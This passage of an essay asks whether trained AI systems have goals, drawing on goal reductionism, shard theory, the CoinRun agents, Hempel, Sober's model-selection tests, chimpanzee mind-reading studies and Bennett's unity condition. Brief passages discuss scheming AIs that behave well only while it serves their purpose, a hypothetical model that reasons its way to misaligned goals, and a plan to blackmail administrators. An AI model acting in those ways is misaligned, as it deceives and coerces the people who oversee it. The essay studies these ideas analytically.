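Increasing N would produce stranger plans, but Belrose and Pope don't expect these to be clever ways of avoiding lawsuits. The classifier was trained on records of past operations, so it gives its highest scores to plans that exaggerate whatever features distinguished the safe ones. The top-scoring plan might be for staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. A plan to blackmail the administrators into cancelling surgery would score no higher, because nothing in the records would have trained the classifier to favour blackmail. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that a trained network would probably search in a more complicated way, but they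 expect the same problem wherever a system uses an internal score to choose among options.

Wentworth mostly accepted this, although he expected learning to push an internal goal towards matching something natural in the world. The example shows that finding an objective inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. The objective still matters, because the AI would choose different plans if the classifier were retrained to predict infections instead of lawsuits.

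Carlsmith made a related point about people. Someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and they mentally represent both that goal and how the ticket serves it. An account that puts behaviour first seems to leave out this part of the explanation. Wentworth thought goal reductionism was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans.

Belrose and Pope allow that a self-aware AI might attribute goals to itself, but hold that its behaviour would still come first. However, the attribution could come before some of the behaviour. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a hypothetical language model that is capable enough to finish a subtask, ask why it was doing it, and trace the reason back to a user's request. The model might then ask why it was following the request at all. If it acts on its answer, those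 actions come after the attribution. A reductionist can count writing down the answer as one more learned behaviour, but still has to mention the goal the AI wrote down to explain its later actions.

### Reading goals from the training data

Belrose and Pope think their view makes an AI's goals easier to predict. Training shapes nearly all AIs to imitate some set of examples, and some of those examples show behaviour we would describe as pursuing a goal. If an AI imitates them well, the same description should also fit the AI.

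Reinforcement learning looks like an exception, since it uses rewards instead of examples to copy. But Belrose and Pope point out that some forms of it are equivalent to updating probabilities on evidence. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In a given context, the policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

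where π₀(a) is the probability that the earlier model gave to response a, r(a) is the reward for that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If β is 0.5 and two responses were equally likely before, one extra point of reward makes the better one e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. A response that had no chance before still has none.

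The formula describes what training aims for in the contexts it covers, so it doesn't determine what the network will do elsewhere. For example, the CoinRun agent's training fitted two goals equally well. Belrose and Pope accept that training data can illustrate conflicting goals, and that nobody yet knows which patterns will guide behavior in unfamiliar situations. One commenter found it encouraging that moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agents, even though countless odd policies would also have fitted the altered levels.

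Wentworth complained that the proposal amounted to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without referring to inner states, and that psychologists had abandoned it for good reasons. One of the essay's authors thought those reasons were poor, and that the case for behaviourism was much stronger for AI anyway because the training algorithms directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. The algorithms do reward actions, but they change these probabilities by changing the network's weights, and those changes could build an internal planner if planning produced the right actions.

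### Shard theory

Pope also helped develop shard theory, which describes how simple heuristics might grow into something more like goals. A shard is an influence on decisions that formed because it led to reward, and that becomes active in certain contexts. In the proponents' example, a baby has learned to grab and drink any juice in front of it. One day it happens to turn around, sees some juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens grabbing, and also strengthens turning around when the baby thinks there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby's responses depend on where it thinks the juice is. It can then begin to plan by choosing movements that it predicts will bring juice into view.

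Several shards can be active at once, and each makes the baby more likely to carry out, or "bids" for, plans that lead to its own kind of reward. A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, so learning tends to make its plans more coherent. One proponent later saw support for the theory in the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, where the cheese's influence depended on how near it was.

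Critics on LessWrong complained that the theory skips the most important part, which is how rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" become shards that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. One critic said that this reintroduced the old puzzle of how heuristics become agents, now inside the head. A proponent agreed that a substantial gap remained but rejected the comparison with a bag of heuristics, saying that shards interlock and build on each other.

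If something like the baby's story is right, goals can be made of heuristics and still be useful for prediction. Once the baby turns towards juice it can't see, learned responses produce every step of its behaviour, and we can also use "it wants the juice" to predict where it will turn.

### Reduction, vagueness and prediction

The dispute conflates the claims that goals reduce to behaviour, that goals are vague, and that attributing goals to an AI adds no predictions. Belrose and Pope argue for the first two. On the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett objected that an AI could robustly pursue goals even if no strong form of goal realism is true. Belrose replied that they had never meant to deny that goals would describe some AIs well.

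Belrose and Pope argue for reducing goals to behaviour because an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario, though they don't consider the argument airtight. A change of goal that made no difference in any scenario would have no practical consequences. Wentworth replied that one could equally reduce goals to a mechanism inside the system. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this objection, and answered that a person's goal may depend partly on their surroundings, so facts about the brain alone may not determine it.

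Even if they are right, "some possible scenario" covers far more than anyone has observed. Suppose there are 1,000 possible mazes, and we have seen an agent's first move in 100 of them. With four possible moves in each maze, 4⁹⁰⁰ policies are consistent with what we have seen. If each maze has a single best first move towards the top right corner, then the claim that the agent always heads there efficiently picks out just one of these policies. The claim is entirely about behaviour, but it makes 900 predictions about moves we haven't seen, so reducing goals to behaviour doesn't make claims about goals empty. Some of those predictions may be false, and a good list of triggers would also make predictions for the new mazes. Whether the goal predicts better than such a list is a separate question.

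The commenter who discussed the chess robot made the same point using the example of a nuclear explosion. An explosion consists only of many neutrons and splitting atoms, and no exact number of atoms has to split before it counts as one. Knowing that an explosion will happen still lets us predict a lot.

Philosophers have long asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or small black dots, and Belrose and Pope answer that no goal has such precise content. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise similar questions about a mouse looking for cheese, such as whether it wants this piece or any piece, and whether it would settle for cheese it could eat only tomorrow or just wants to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score for it shows only how well some formal model fits the system.

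A vague goal can still yield definite predictions. We can treat it as a group of more precise goals that fit the evidence equally well. If they all call for the same action, we can predict that action without choosing between them. For example, we can expect a tennis player to return an easy ball without knowing whether the player wants to win or to win by a wide margin. The chess commenter argued that the case for AI risk doesn't require goals to be specified more precisely than this. A chess program will find winning strategies that nobody has seen before, even if nobody can specify its goal exactly.

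Assuming that a chess program is trying to win predicts its legal moves well but fails almost everywhere else. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that such a program does nothing about its opponent's illegal moves, doesn't look for more games to win, and doesn't set traps for weaker players, and concludes that it has no goal of winning. In the comments, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied that chess programs do pursue goals and are safe only because their range of possible actions is so small. The author and the commenter agree about what the program will do but disagree about how wide a range of situations a goal must cover to count as one.

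The claim that goal talk predicts nothing extra goes further than reductionism. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who makes this claim about a trained AI. The sceptic calls the AI goal-directed, but means only that it reliably gets high reward in training, and refuses to predict that its behaviour elsewhere will point in any one direction. Carlsmith takes this view seriously, and lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways that work on AI alignment could be badly misguided.

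The sceptic's position would undermine predictions of scheming much more than goal reductionism does. A schemer behaves well only while it calculates that this serves its purpose, so calling an AI a schemer implies that it would behave differently given a good enough opportunity. Carlsmith thinks scheming may take more goal-directedness than the training tasks require. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win, but it is brittle in other ways and would have to be far more goal-directed to scheme. A reductionist can accept all of this and describe scheming as a pattern of behaviour across situations, including some absent from training.

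## Whether the two descriptions can predict different behaviour

A sceptic can argue that a goal description predicts nothing extra because it abbreviates a set of responses, and an abbreviation predicts exactly what the longer version predicts. On this view, "it wants to go right" can never predict different behaviour from the list of triggers that make the CoinRun agent go right, so no experiment could favour one over the other. We can call this the no-competition argument.

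Psychologists discussed an earlier version of this question. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner criticized theories in which an observable event produces an inner state and the state produces a response. If each step follows a law, then a law also connects the event to the response, and Skinner thought psychologists could save themselves trouble by studying that law directly. The philosopher Carl Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) turned this into a general puzzle about science. Theoretical terms seem unnecessary whether or not they succeed in linking observations, because if they succeed, a law that links the observations directly can replace them, and if they fail, we have no use for them.

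One of Hempel's examples shows when the no-competition argument works. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A more accurate law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so we can replace the term with its definition, and no observation could support one wording over the other. If goals were related to responses in this way, the argument would be correct.

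Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, and two colleagues tried to define an expectation in similar terms. In their example, a hungry rat has learned to run along a certain path, and the experimenter then blocks that path and opens several others. The rat expects food at a place if it then runs down the path that points there. Hempel explained that this definition goes wrong for rats that nobody tests. In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so every rat that has never been in the maze would count as expecting food there. Rudolf Carnap proposed applying the definition only to rats under the test conditions, which leaves open what the others expect. We could instead say that the rat is in a state that would cause it to take that path if tested. This covers the untested rats but goes beyond what anyone has observed.

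### Which responses the goal abbreviates

The same choice arises for the no-competition argument, because "a set of responses" can mean two things. It can mean every response the agent would make in any possible situation. An accurate goal description would add nothing to a complete list of those responses, but nobody has such a list. Each pixel of a CoinRun image has three colour values from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has almost 30,000 digits. Researchers can find the response to any one image by running the network on it, but then they are observing the response instead of predicting it.

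Alternatively, "a set of responses" can mean the responses observed so far. We do have that list, but a goal description doesn't just abbreviate it, because it also covers untried situations, like the 900 unseen mazes in the earlier example. The no-competition argument seems convincing only if we switch meanings partway through, accepting the premises with the complete list in mind and drawing the conclusion about the observed list.

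A list of observed responses predicts nothing about a new situation until someone adds a rule for extending it. One rule is that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar situation on the list. Another is that each familiar feature will push the agent towards the action that feature usually prompts, and unfamiliar features will have no effect. Predictions from these rules can differ from each other and from those based on the goal.

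Suppose we have watched an agent in many mazes, and it always reached the top right corner by the shortest route. Whenever a fork had a branch to the right, that branch was the shortest way, and the agent took it. We then put the agent in a maze where the right-hand branch is a dead end and the branch going up leads to the corner. If we extend the list of its past responses by similarity, we predict it will turn right. If we think it wants to reach the corner and can see the whole maze, we predict it will go up.

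The goal description also needed extra assumptions here, about what the agent can see and how well it plans. If the agent turned right, someone could defend the goal description by saying that the agent hadn't noticed the dead end. If it went up, someone could make the list fit by adding the entry "right-hand branch blocked: go up". Neither change would be a prediction, so the experiment compares the goal and the list as people extended them to the new maze before seeing the result.

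### Thirst as an intervening variable

Animal psychologists found a way to make this comparison with measurements. They call a state an "intervening variable" if it is assumed to lie between stimuli and responses, so that many stimuli affect many responses through it. The usual example is thirst, which comes from the psychologist Neal Miller. He considered three ways to make a rat thirsty: withholding water, feeding it dry food and injecting it with salt solution. He also considered three measures of thirst: how fast the rat presses a bar to get water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking.

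If three causes each act separately on three responses, we need 3 × 3 = 9 links to describe what happens. If they all act through thirst, we need only six, three into thirst and three out of it. Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, used this example to explain what an animal might gain by recognizing another's state of mind. An animal can't perceive such a state directly, so it has to rely on the other's behaviour and surroundings. But if it groups many signs under one state, it can draw many predictions from that state without learning a separate rule for each pair of sign and prediction.

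Connecting m causes to n responses takes m × n links if they are direct, and m + n if they pass through a shared state. Ten causes and ten responses would need 100 direct links but only 20 through a shared state. With two of each, both totals are four, and with one of each, adding the state raises the total from one to two. Hoffman's main reservation in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading* (2003), a set of notes on the chapter, is that a simpler description may not show whether an animal really has a concept of minds.

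A shared state shortens the description and also rules out results that separate links would allow. Suppose a day without water makes a rat press the bar 40 times and drink 20 millilitres, and a salt injection makes it press 20 times. If both causes act only through thirst, and each response is proportional to thirst, the injection produced half as much thirst and the rat should drink 10 millilitres. With nine separate links, it could drink any amount after the injection.

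Describing the nine links separately takes nine measured numbers, while describing them through a shared state takes only five, because that description has six links but the unit for measuring thirst is arbitrary. Five well-chosen measurements therefore predict the other four. If those predictions fail, we need a more complicated account than a single thirst state that works in this simple way.

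Thirst is close to what we ordinarily call wanting water. According to *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, learning theorists broadly agree that a drive such as thirst is an intervening variable, which they define by the operations that produce it and the behaviour they measure. A goal description also uses what the animal believes about where the water is.

### Chains and forks

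Counting links does not show whether the animal has the state. In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a way to test for an intervening variable using data. His later abstract, *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), explains the idea by contrasting causal chains with causal forks.

In a chain, a stimulus affects an inner state, which affects one response. Suppose the stimulus turns the state on half the time, and the response has a probability of 0.9 when the state is on and 0.1 when it is off. The response then occurs half the time, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A direct link from the stimulus to the response, with a probability of 0.5, predicts the same rate, so no amount of data on how often this stimulus leads to this response could distinguish the two models.

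A fork adds a second response that depends on the same state. Suppose it has the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and that nothing else connects the two responses. Each of them still occurs half the time, but they now tend to occur together. The probability of both is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

If the stimulus instead triggers each response independently, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The models also differ about how often we should see only one response:

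| Outcome | Shared inner state | Independent triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 41% | 25% |
| Exactly one response | 18% | 50% |
| Neither response | 41% | 25% |

Statisticians describe this difference in terms of screening off. A factor screens off two events from each other if, once we know about the factor, learning that one event occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. The stimulus screens off the responses from each other when they have independent triggers, but not when they have a shared state. With a shared state, someone who knows that the stimulus was present should raise the probability of the second response from 0.5 to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82 on seeing the first.

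The difference is large enough to detect in a few trials. If the shared state exists, each trial gives on average about 0.32 bits of evidence for it. Twenty trials give about 6.4 bits, so the results will typically be about 80 times as probable under the shared-state model as under the other.

A correlation of this kind shows that the responses have some common cause, but not what that cause is. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, makes this point with an example from child development. At around 18 months, children start sorting objects into categories without being asked and wanting names for everything. The timing suggests a common cause, but the claim that this cause is a new way of representing objects needs its own evidence. Likewise, two responses of a trained agent might be correlated because of a goal or because of an unrecorded feature of the input.

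### When the situation fixes the state

The test works only if the state varies while the stimulus stays the same. If the stimulus always turns the state on, each response occurs 90% of the time and both occur 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which is also the result for independent triggers with probabilities of 0.9.

In general, if the stimulus turns the state on with probability p, the shared state makes joint responses more common than independent triggers do by

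p × (1 − p) × (a − b)²

where a and b are the probabilities of each response with the state on and off. With 0.9 and 0.1 for a and b, the gap shrinks quickly as p approaches 1:

| How often the stimulus turns the state on | Both responses, shared state | Both responses, independent triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.0% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| 99% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 100% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

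The CoinRun network belongs in the bottom row. It has no memory, so a given image always produces the same activity inside it, and only the final draw of an action is random. Showing the network the same image repeatedly therefore can't reveal whether two of its responses share an inner state.

Combining results from different images doesn't by itself distinguish a single state from two separate triggers. If half the images turn the state on and the other half turn it off, the two responses will occur together 41% of the time overall. Two separate triggers that happened to respond to the same images would give the same figure.

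Testing the system in new situations could help tell the two descriptions apart. If the two responses share a state, a new kind of image that makes the first response more likely by turning on that state should also make the second more likely. If the responses have separate triggers, the image might still make both more likely, but its effect on the first would give us no reason to expect an effect on the second.

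Researchers can also intervene. *Great apes and children infer causal relations* (Volter and colleagues, 2016) discusses how to find out whether wind alone makes fruit fall from a tree or monkeys do too. An observer can watch how often fruit falls with each cause present or absent, or chase the monkeys away while the wind stays the same. With a network, researchers can change the internal activity directly, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw feature. If changing one state alters both responses while the input stays fixed, the input alone can't explain why the responses occur together.

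### Counting parameters in the chimpanzee experiments

Sober also compares the models when the situation fixes the state, using differences between situations instead of correlations within one. He applied this method to a dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others can see.

In *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, Fitzpatrick describes the experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000 and 2001. Dominant chimpanzees usually take all the food they can get and punish subordinates who compete for it. In the experiments, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room that contained two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but an opaque barrier hid one from the dominant. The experimenters released the subordinate shortly before the dominant, and the subordinate tended to go for the hidden piece.

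The experimenters then tested simpler explanations. In some trials they kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen, so the subordinate couldn't be reacting to the dominant's movements. When they replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one, the preference disappeared, so subordinates don't simply like food behind barriers. In the later study, subordinates went for a piece of food more often if the dominant hadn't watched the experimenters hide it, or if the experimenters had replaced a dominant that had watched with one that hadn't.

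Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know something about what others see. On the rival view, chimpanzees only read behaviour, using rules such as "a dominant is less likely to take food behind an opaque barrier". Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, two of Hare's co-authors, replied that this view needs a different rule for almost every experiment. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober gives a statistical reason why needing so many rules might matter.

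Sober's mind-reading model has two adjustable parameters, which are numbers estimated from the data. They are the probabilities that a subordinate takes the food when it believes the dominant saw the food hidden and when it believes the dominant didn't. The behaviour-reading model has six parameters, in three pairs: the probabilities with and without an opaque barrier, with and without a transparent barrier, and with the dominant absent or present when the food was hidden.

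The six-parameter model will fit the existing data at least as well, because it can give each situation its own probability. But some of the differences it fits will be accidents of the sample, which makes it worse at predicting new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate a model's predictive accuracy without bias by calculating

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

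Here L(M) is the highest probability that model M can give the data, k is the number of parameters, and the logarithm is natural. This is the Akaike criterion. The six-parameter model has four more parameters than the other model, so it scores better only if it makes the data more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable.

Suppose that, in 50 trials of each of the six situations, subordinates take the food 42 and 38 times in the two where the dominant didn't see it, and 15, 12, 18 and 15 times in the other four. The mind-reading model has two parameters, the averages of 80% and 30%. The behaviour-reading model uses six separate percentages, which raises the log-likelihood by only about 1.4. This is less than the penalty of 4, so the mind-reading model scores better. If the counts were instead 45 and 35, and 20, 15, 10 and 15, the rise would be about 5.7 and the behaviour-reading model would score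 better. With the same percentages but only 25 trials per situation, the rise would be about 2.8, and the mind-reading model would score better again. Which model scores better therefore depends on how much the situations differ and how much data there is.

Experimenters can observe where the barrier is but not what the subordinate believes, so for this calculation Sober assumes that the situation, together with the animal's other mental states, always determines the belief. The test for forks doesn't work under this condition, but the criterion can still distinguish the models because they make different predictions about whether the rates should be the same in different situations.

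It also estimates accuracy only for new data of the same kind as the old. The two goals fit CoinRun levels with the coin at the end equally well, so it would give them the same score on those levels if both had the same number of parameters.

### The case for behaviour-reading

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reject the idea that mind-reading is the simpler explanation. They think chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next. To infer that a dominant chimpanzee has seen the food, a subordinate must first notice something observable, such as that the dominant was present and facing it. But once the subordinate has noticed this, it can predict that the dominant will go for the food without considering what the dominant has seen. So the mind-reading explanation includes everything in the behaviour-reading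 explanation and adds a step.

They argue that better controls of the usual kind won't help. When the experimenters swapped the dominant chimpanzees, for example, the subordinate could have reasoned that the new one wasn't there when the food was hidden and so probably wouldn't go for it. In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, Halina (2015) recognizes this as Hempel's dilemma applied to the chimpanzee's own reasoning. If the animal can infer a mental state from an observable cue and use it to predict behaviour, it can also predict the behaviour directly from the cue.

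Halina thinks that a varied collection of experiments can overcome this, though no single experiment can. Chimpanzees treat closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned back alike, and these have no obvious observable feature in common. Halina adds that defenders of behaviour-reading rarely say in advance which rules chimpanzees should have. They usually propose a rule after an experiment, to explain its result.

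The two sides partly mean different things by "simple". Fitzpatrick distinguishes the unity of an explanation, which favours mind-reading because one concept covers many experiments, from the number of kinds of representation it requires, which favours behaviour-reading. The Akaike criterion measures neither directly, since it counts only adjustable parameters. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) presents Clatterbuck's argument that Sober's approach doesn't adequately answer Povinelli and Vonk, and that we should instead apply model selection to the models of behaviour that chimpanzees themselves use. A mind-reading model might then benefit a chimpanzee by helping it predict behaviour.

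Sober also suggested testing for a fork by combining two experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues. In one, chimpanzees preferred to steal food through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. In the other, they chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. If a chimpanzee understands that its rival might notice it, then choosing the opaque tunnel should make it more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor shortly afterwards. If it has learned separate rules about tunnels and trapdoors, knowing one choice should not help us predict the other once we take the situation into account.

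Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objects that behaviour-reading can be just as unified. A chimpanzee might group both cases under "being detected", a concept that needn't involve minds, since litmus paper also detects things. Its choices in the two cases would then be correlated too. This seems right. A correlation in the combined experiment would count against separate rules for tunnels and trapdoors, but it wouldn't show whether the common cause was a concept of noticing or of detection.

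Povinelli and Vonk proposed another kind of test. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and learns that it can see through the blue one but not the red one. It then sees other individuals, here people, wearing the buckets for the first time. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be relying on a rule about how people in buckets behave. Andrews doubts that even this would settle the question, at least in a version with goggles, because the chimpanzee might have learned only that it can't do things while wearing the opaque pair, and might expect the same of others. In 2026 Sober still described the debate as unresolved.

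### From other minds to goals

Both of Sober's models assume that subordinate chimpanzees want food and want to avoid punishment. The models differ only in the beliefs they attribute to the chimpanzees, so the results are not evidence about whether goals are real. The dispute also concerns whether chimpanzees use a particular concept, whereas in goal attribution we apply the concept to the agent. Our question is therefore closer to Hempel's original one about the terms scientists use.

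The statistical argument still carries over, because it depends only on whether many situations act through one state or through many. Sober notes that it also applies when we compare a model with no mental states to one with simple beliefs and desires. In his invented example, a chimpanzee can send food to itself, to another chimpanzee, to both or to neither. It feeds both 49% of the time, only itself 46%, only the other 3% and neither 2%. A model in which it cares only about its own food doesn't fit these figures perfectly, but it may still score better than one that adds a concern for others. The main parameter in the self-interested model represents how much the chimpanzee prefers getting food to going without.

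Suppose an agent in mazes meets 20 kinds of fork, each with two branches, only one of which leads to the top right corner. A list of triggers might use 20 parameters, each giving how often the agent turns left at one kind of fork. A goal model might use just one, the probability that the agent takes the branch to the corner. The list would be preferred only if it made the data more than e¹⁹, or about 180 million, times as probable as the goal model does.

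A systematic exception can easily meet that threshold. If the agent takes the branch to the corner 90% of the time at 19 kinds of fork and only 10% of the time at the other kind, then with 100 trials at each kind, the list's log-likelihood is about 160 higher than the goal's. A third model, in which the agent heads for the corner except at that one kind of fork, would do better than either because it fits as well as the list with only two parameters. The best description of an agent may therefore combine a goal with a trigger, much as "it goes to the corner unless the cheese looks near" improves on a simple goal for the network that Mini and colleagues studied.

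The best model also depends on whose behaviour we want to predict. One of the studies behind Sober's example found no concern for others in the pooled results from six chimpanzees, although two of them showed possible signs of altruism. Sober sees no contradiction in using one model for the group and others for individuals. Similarly, "they prefer yellow" may be a reasonable summary of a hundred maze agents trained with different random seeds, even if some respond only to red light and others only to green.

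The Akaike criterion does favour goals in one respect, because it penalises each number estimated from the data but not the calculation of which branch leads to the corner. That calculation also made the length of a goal description depend on who supplies the planner. The criterion also adds no penalty for trying fifty possible goals and keeping the one that fits best. Povinelli and Vonk could raise a similar objection, since an agent that heads for the corner must detect walls and openings, just as an agent with a list of triggers must.

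Andrews's objection has an equivalent here. Someone could replace the 20 triggers with a single rule, "if a branch leads to the corner, take it". This response description would predict the same turns as the goal in both old and new mazes, so no experiment on the agent's turns could separate them. But it is no longer a list of separate responses to simple features of the input. Its trigger depends on where a branch leads, so anyone using it has to work out the route to the corner, as they would if they attributed the goal to the agent.

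## Bennett's condition that a goal must unite behaviour no single trigger explains

Jonathan Bennett argued that a goal must unite behaviour that no single stimulus-response rule covers, a requirement he called the unity condition. It offers a way to decide whether "if a branch leads to the corner, take it" is a trigger or a goal. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) urged Dennett to adopt the condition openly, since Dennett often seemed to rely on it already.

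A thermostat fails the condition because one rule covers everything it does. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. We could also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees and closes its switch because it thinks this will warm the room. Bennett concludes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that when a single mechanical account matches the goal account this closely, we should reject the goal account as false.

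One of Bennett's imaginary animals fails this condition. Whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth. This may well get it food, but we can describe what it does in terms of the chemical and the movement, without mentioning a goal.

Another animal runs, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. In each episode, the animal has evidence that something it can do will get it food, and it does that thing. No single cue or movement is common to all the episodes.

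In Bennett's terms, inputs form a sensory kind if they share a property of their own, such as a colour or a smell, and an evidential kind if they indicate the same thing, such as food within reach. Movements form a motor kind if they share a form, and an instrumental kind if they share a likely result. A rule that links one sensory kind to one motor kind leaves no room for a goal. "If a branch leads to the corner, take it" links an evidential kind to an instrumental one, so by Bennett's standard it describes a goal in other words.

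Bennett also explains why we might want to describe behaviour in terms of goals even if physics can account for every movement. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), he imagines a physiologist who knows almost everything about the brain of an animal threatened by a predator. The physiologist can predict that the animal will go to a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

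### Allowing for mistakes

An animal looking for food may pounce on leaves that the wind rustled. If the unity condition required food to be available every time, this pounce would break the pattern. Bennett therefore compares each episode with a group of environments that he calls the comparison set. An environment belongs to the set if it meets two requirements:

- it resembles the actual environment in relevant ways, given what the animal can perceive
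- the animal really could get food there by doing something

The goal fits the episode if the animal moves in a way that would probably get it food in an environment from this set. The pounce fits, because in similar environments an edible animal made the rustling. Because the movement only has to be one that would probably succeed, the goal can still fit if the animal's paw slips.

This allowance could let us attribute a goal that the CoinRun tests seemed to rule out. When researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it. Someone could still say that the agents wanted the coin but mistook the altered levels for training levels, where running right does lead to it.

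Bennett's test for attributing mistakes counts against saying that the ordinary CoinRun agent wants coins and misses them by mistake. He imagines an animal that catches flies and sometimes catches a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. If the animal also gets flies in other ways, and passes up all other chances to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies and took the bark by mistake. Nobody has found a second way that the CoinRun agent gets coins. It usually passes up coins in plain view, and saying that it moves to the right describes the same runs without attributing a mistake.

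### A matter of degree

Bennett rejects attributing a goal when a single mechanism produces the whole pattern of behaviour, and favours it when thousands of mechanisms do. For many cases in between, he calls attributing a goal "permissible but not very good".

Counting mechanisms takes some care because one mechanism can produce varied movements. Suppose the nearness of a fly triggers a chameleon's tongue, and the fly's position sets the direction. The movements differ from catch to catch, but only because a few adjustable quantities vary, so Bennett counts one mechanism. He expects that people who learned this would stop thinking of the chameleon as pursuing a goal.

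The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its goals when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Another philosopher, Christopher Peacocke, objected that the condition denies goals to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett answered that varied cues are enough. An animal that gives the same alarm call in response to many different signs of a predator satisfies the condition. Varied movements, however, would need varied cues to succeed reliably. If the same smell sometimes led an animal to run, sometimes to climb and sometimes to dig, and it usually got food, nothing would explain how it chose the right movement.

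In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, Bennett (1988) looks for a regular pattern of getting the same result in different ways as evidence that an animal is doing more than following a drill. He does not require the behaviour to be unprecedented, because if nothing in the animal's experience connected the action with the result, its success would be luck.

The condition resembles the rule that we should never credit an animal with a more sophisticated mind than its behaviour requires. Bennett had accepted this rule for years, but by *How to read minds in behavior* (1991) he had come to see it as only advice. If two explanations predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is right. Until then, betting on the simpler mind is sensible on Earth, where most minds happen to be fairly simple, but would be a bad bet on a planet where most were sophisticated. It may also be a bad bet for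 young children and chimpanzees.

If competing explanations predict the same behaviour, Bennett applies the ordinary preference for less complex theories, which can favour a theory that attributes a more sophisticated mind. Suppose an animal understands one, two and three, but uses four only to compare groups of four with other groups. We would normally say that it lacks the concept of four. But if our best theory of how it grasps the smaller numbers implied that it also had the concept of four, and we had evidence of similar obstacles in its thinking, we should say that it has the concept but can't use it fully.

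The unity condition, by contrast, specifies what evidence would justify attributing a goal. Bennett separates the condition from the rule less sharply in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, where he suggests that the condition may be a special case of the rule.

### Climbing trees or believing in leopards

The same reasoning helps us decide which goal to attribute. The goal should include an outcome only if that outcome identifies the situations in which the behaviour occurs and no simpler description does.

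Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb trees. The monkey may have wanted them to climb, or to believe that a leopard was near. We could check whether it also calls when they are already in trees. But even if it does, it may only want them to be in trees, whether by climbing or by staying there.

A better test requires companions that run, freeze or dig in response to the call, depending on their circumstances. It is simpler to say that the caller wants them to do whatever is appropriate when a leopard is nearby than to say that it wants a very complicated list of responses. Bennett thinks that, without language, this is as close as we can get to evidence that the caller wants them to believe something.

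Bennett then noticed a problem with the predator example, which is that every response keeps the companions from being eaten, and the caller may want only that. He therefore invented an object called a Quark, which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If a monkey's calls prompt whichever use suits its companions at the time, the calls have no single physical result in common. We would then have a reason to say that the monkey wants its companions to believe that a Quark is nearby. Bennett was unsure whether any nonhuman animal would ever provide such evidence.

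### Flies or black dots

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor asks what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. If nearly all the black dots around it are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will catch the same meals. Fodor argues that natural selection can't settle what the frog intends, since both kinds of frog would do equally well. One aim would be more valuable to the species than the other only if most of the dots were something else, such as pellets.

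According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, frogs snap at anything suitably small, dark and moving, so we should expect a frog to snap at a pellet fired past it. We couldn't tell from this whether the frog wanted a small dark thing and got one, or wanted a fly and made a mistake.

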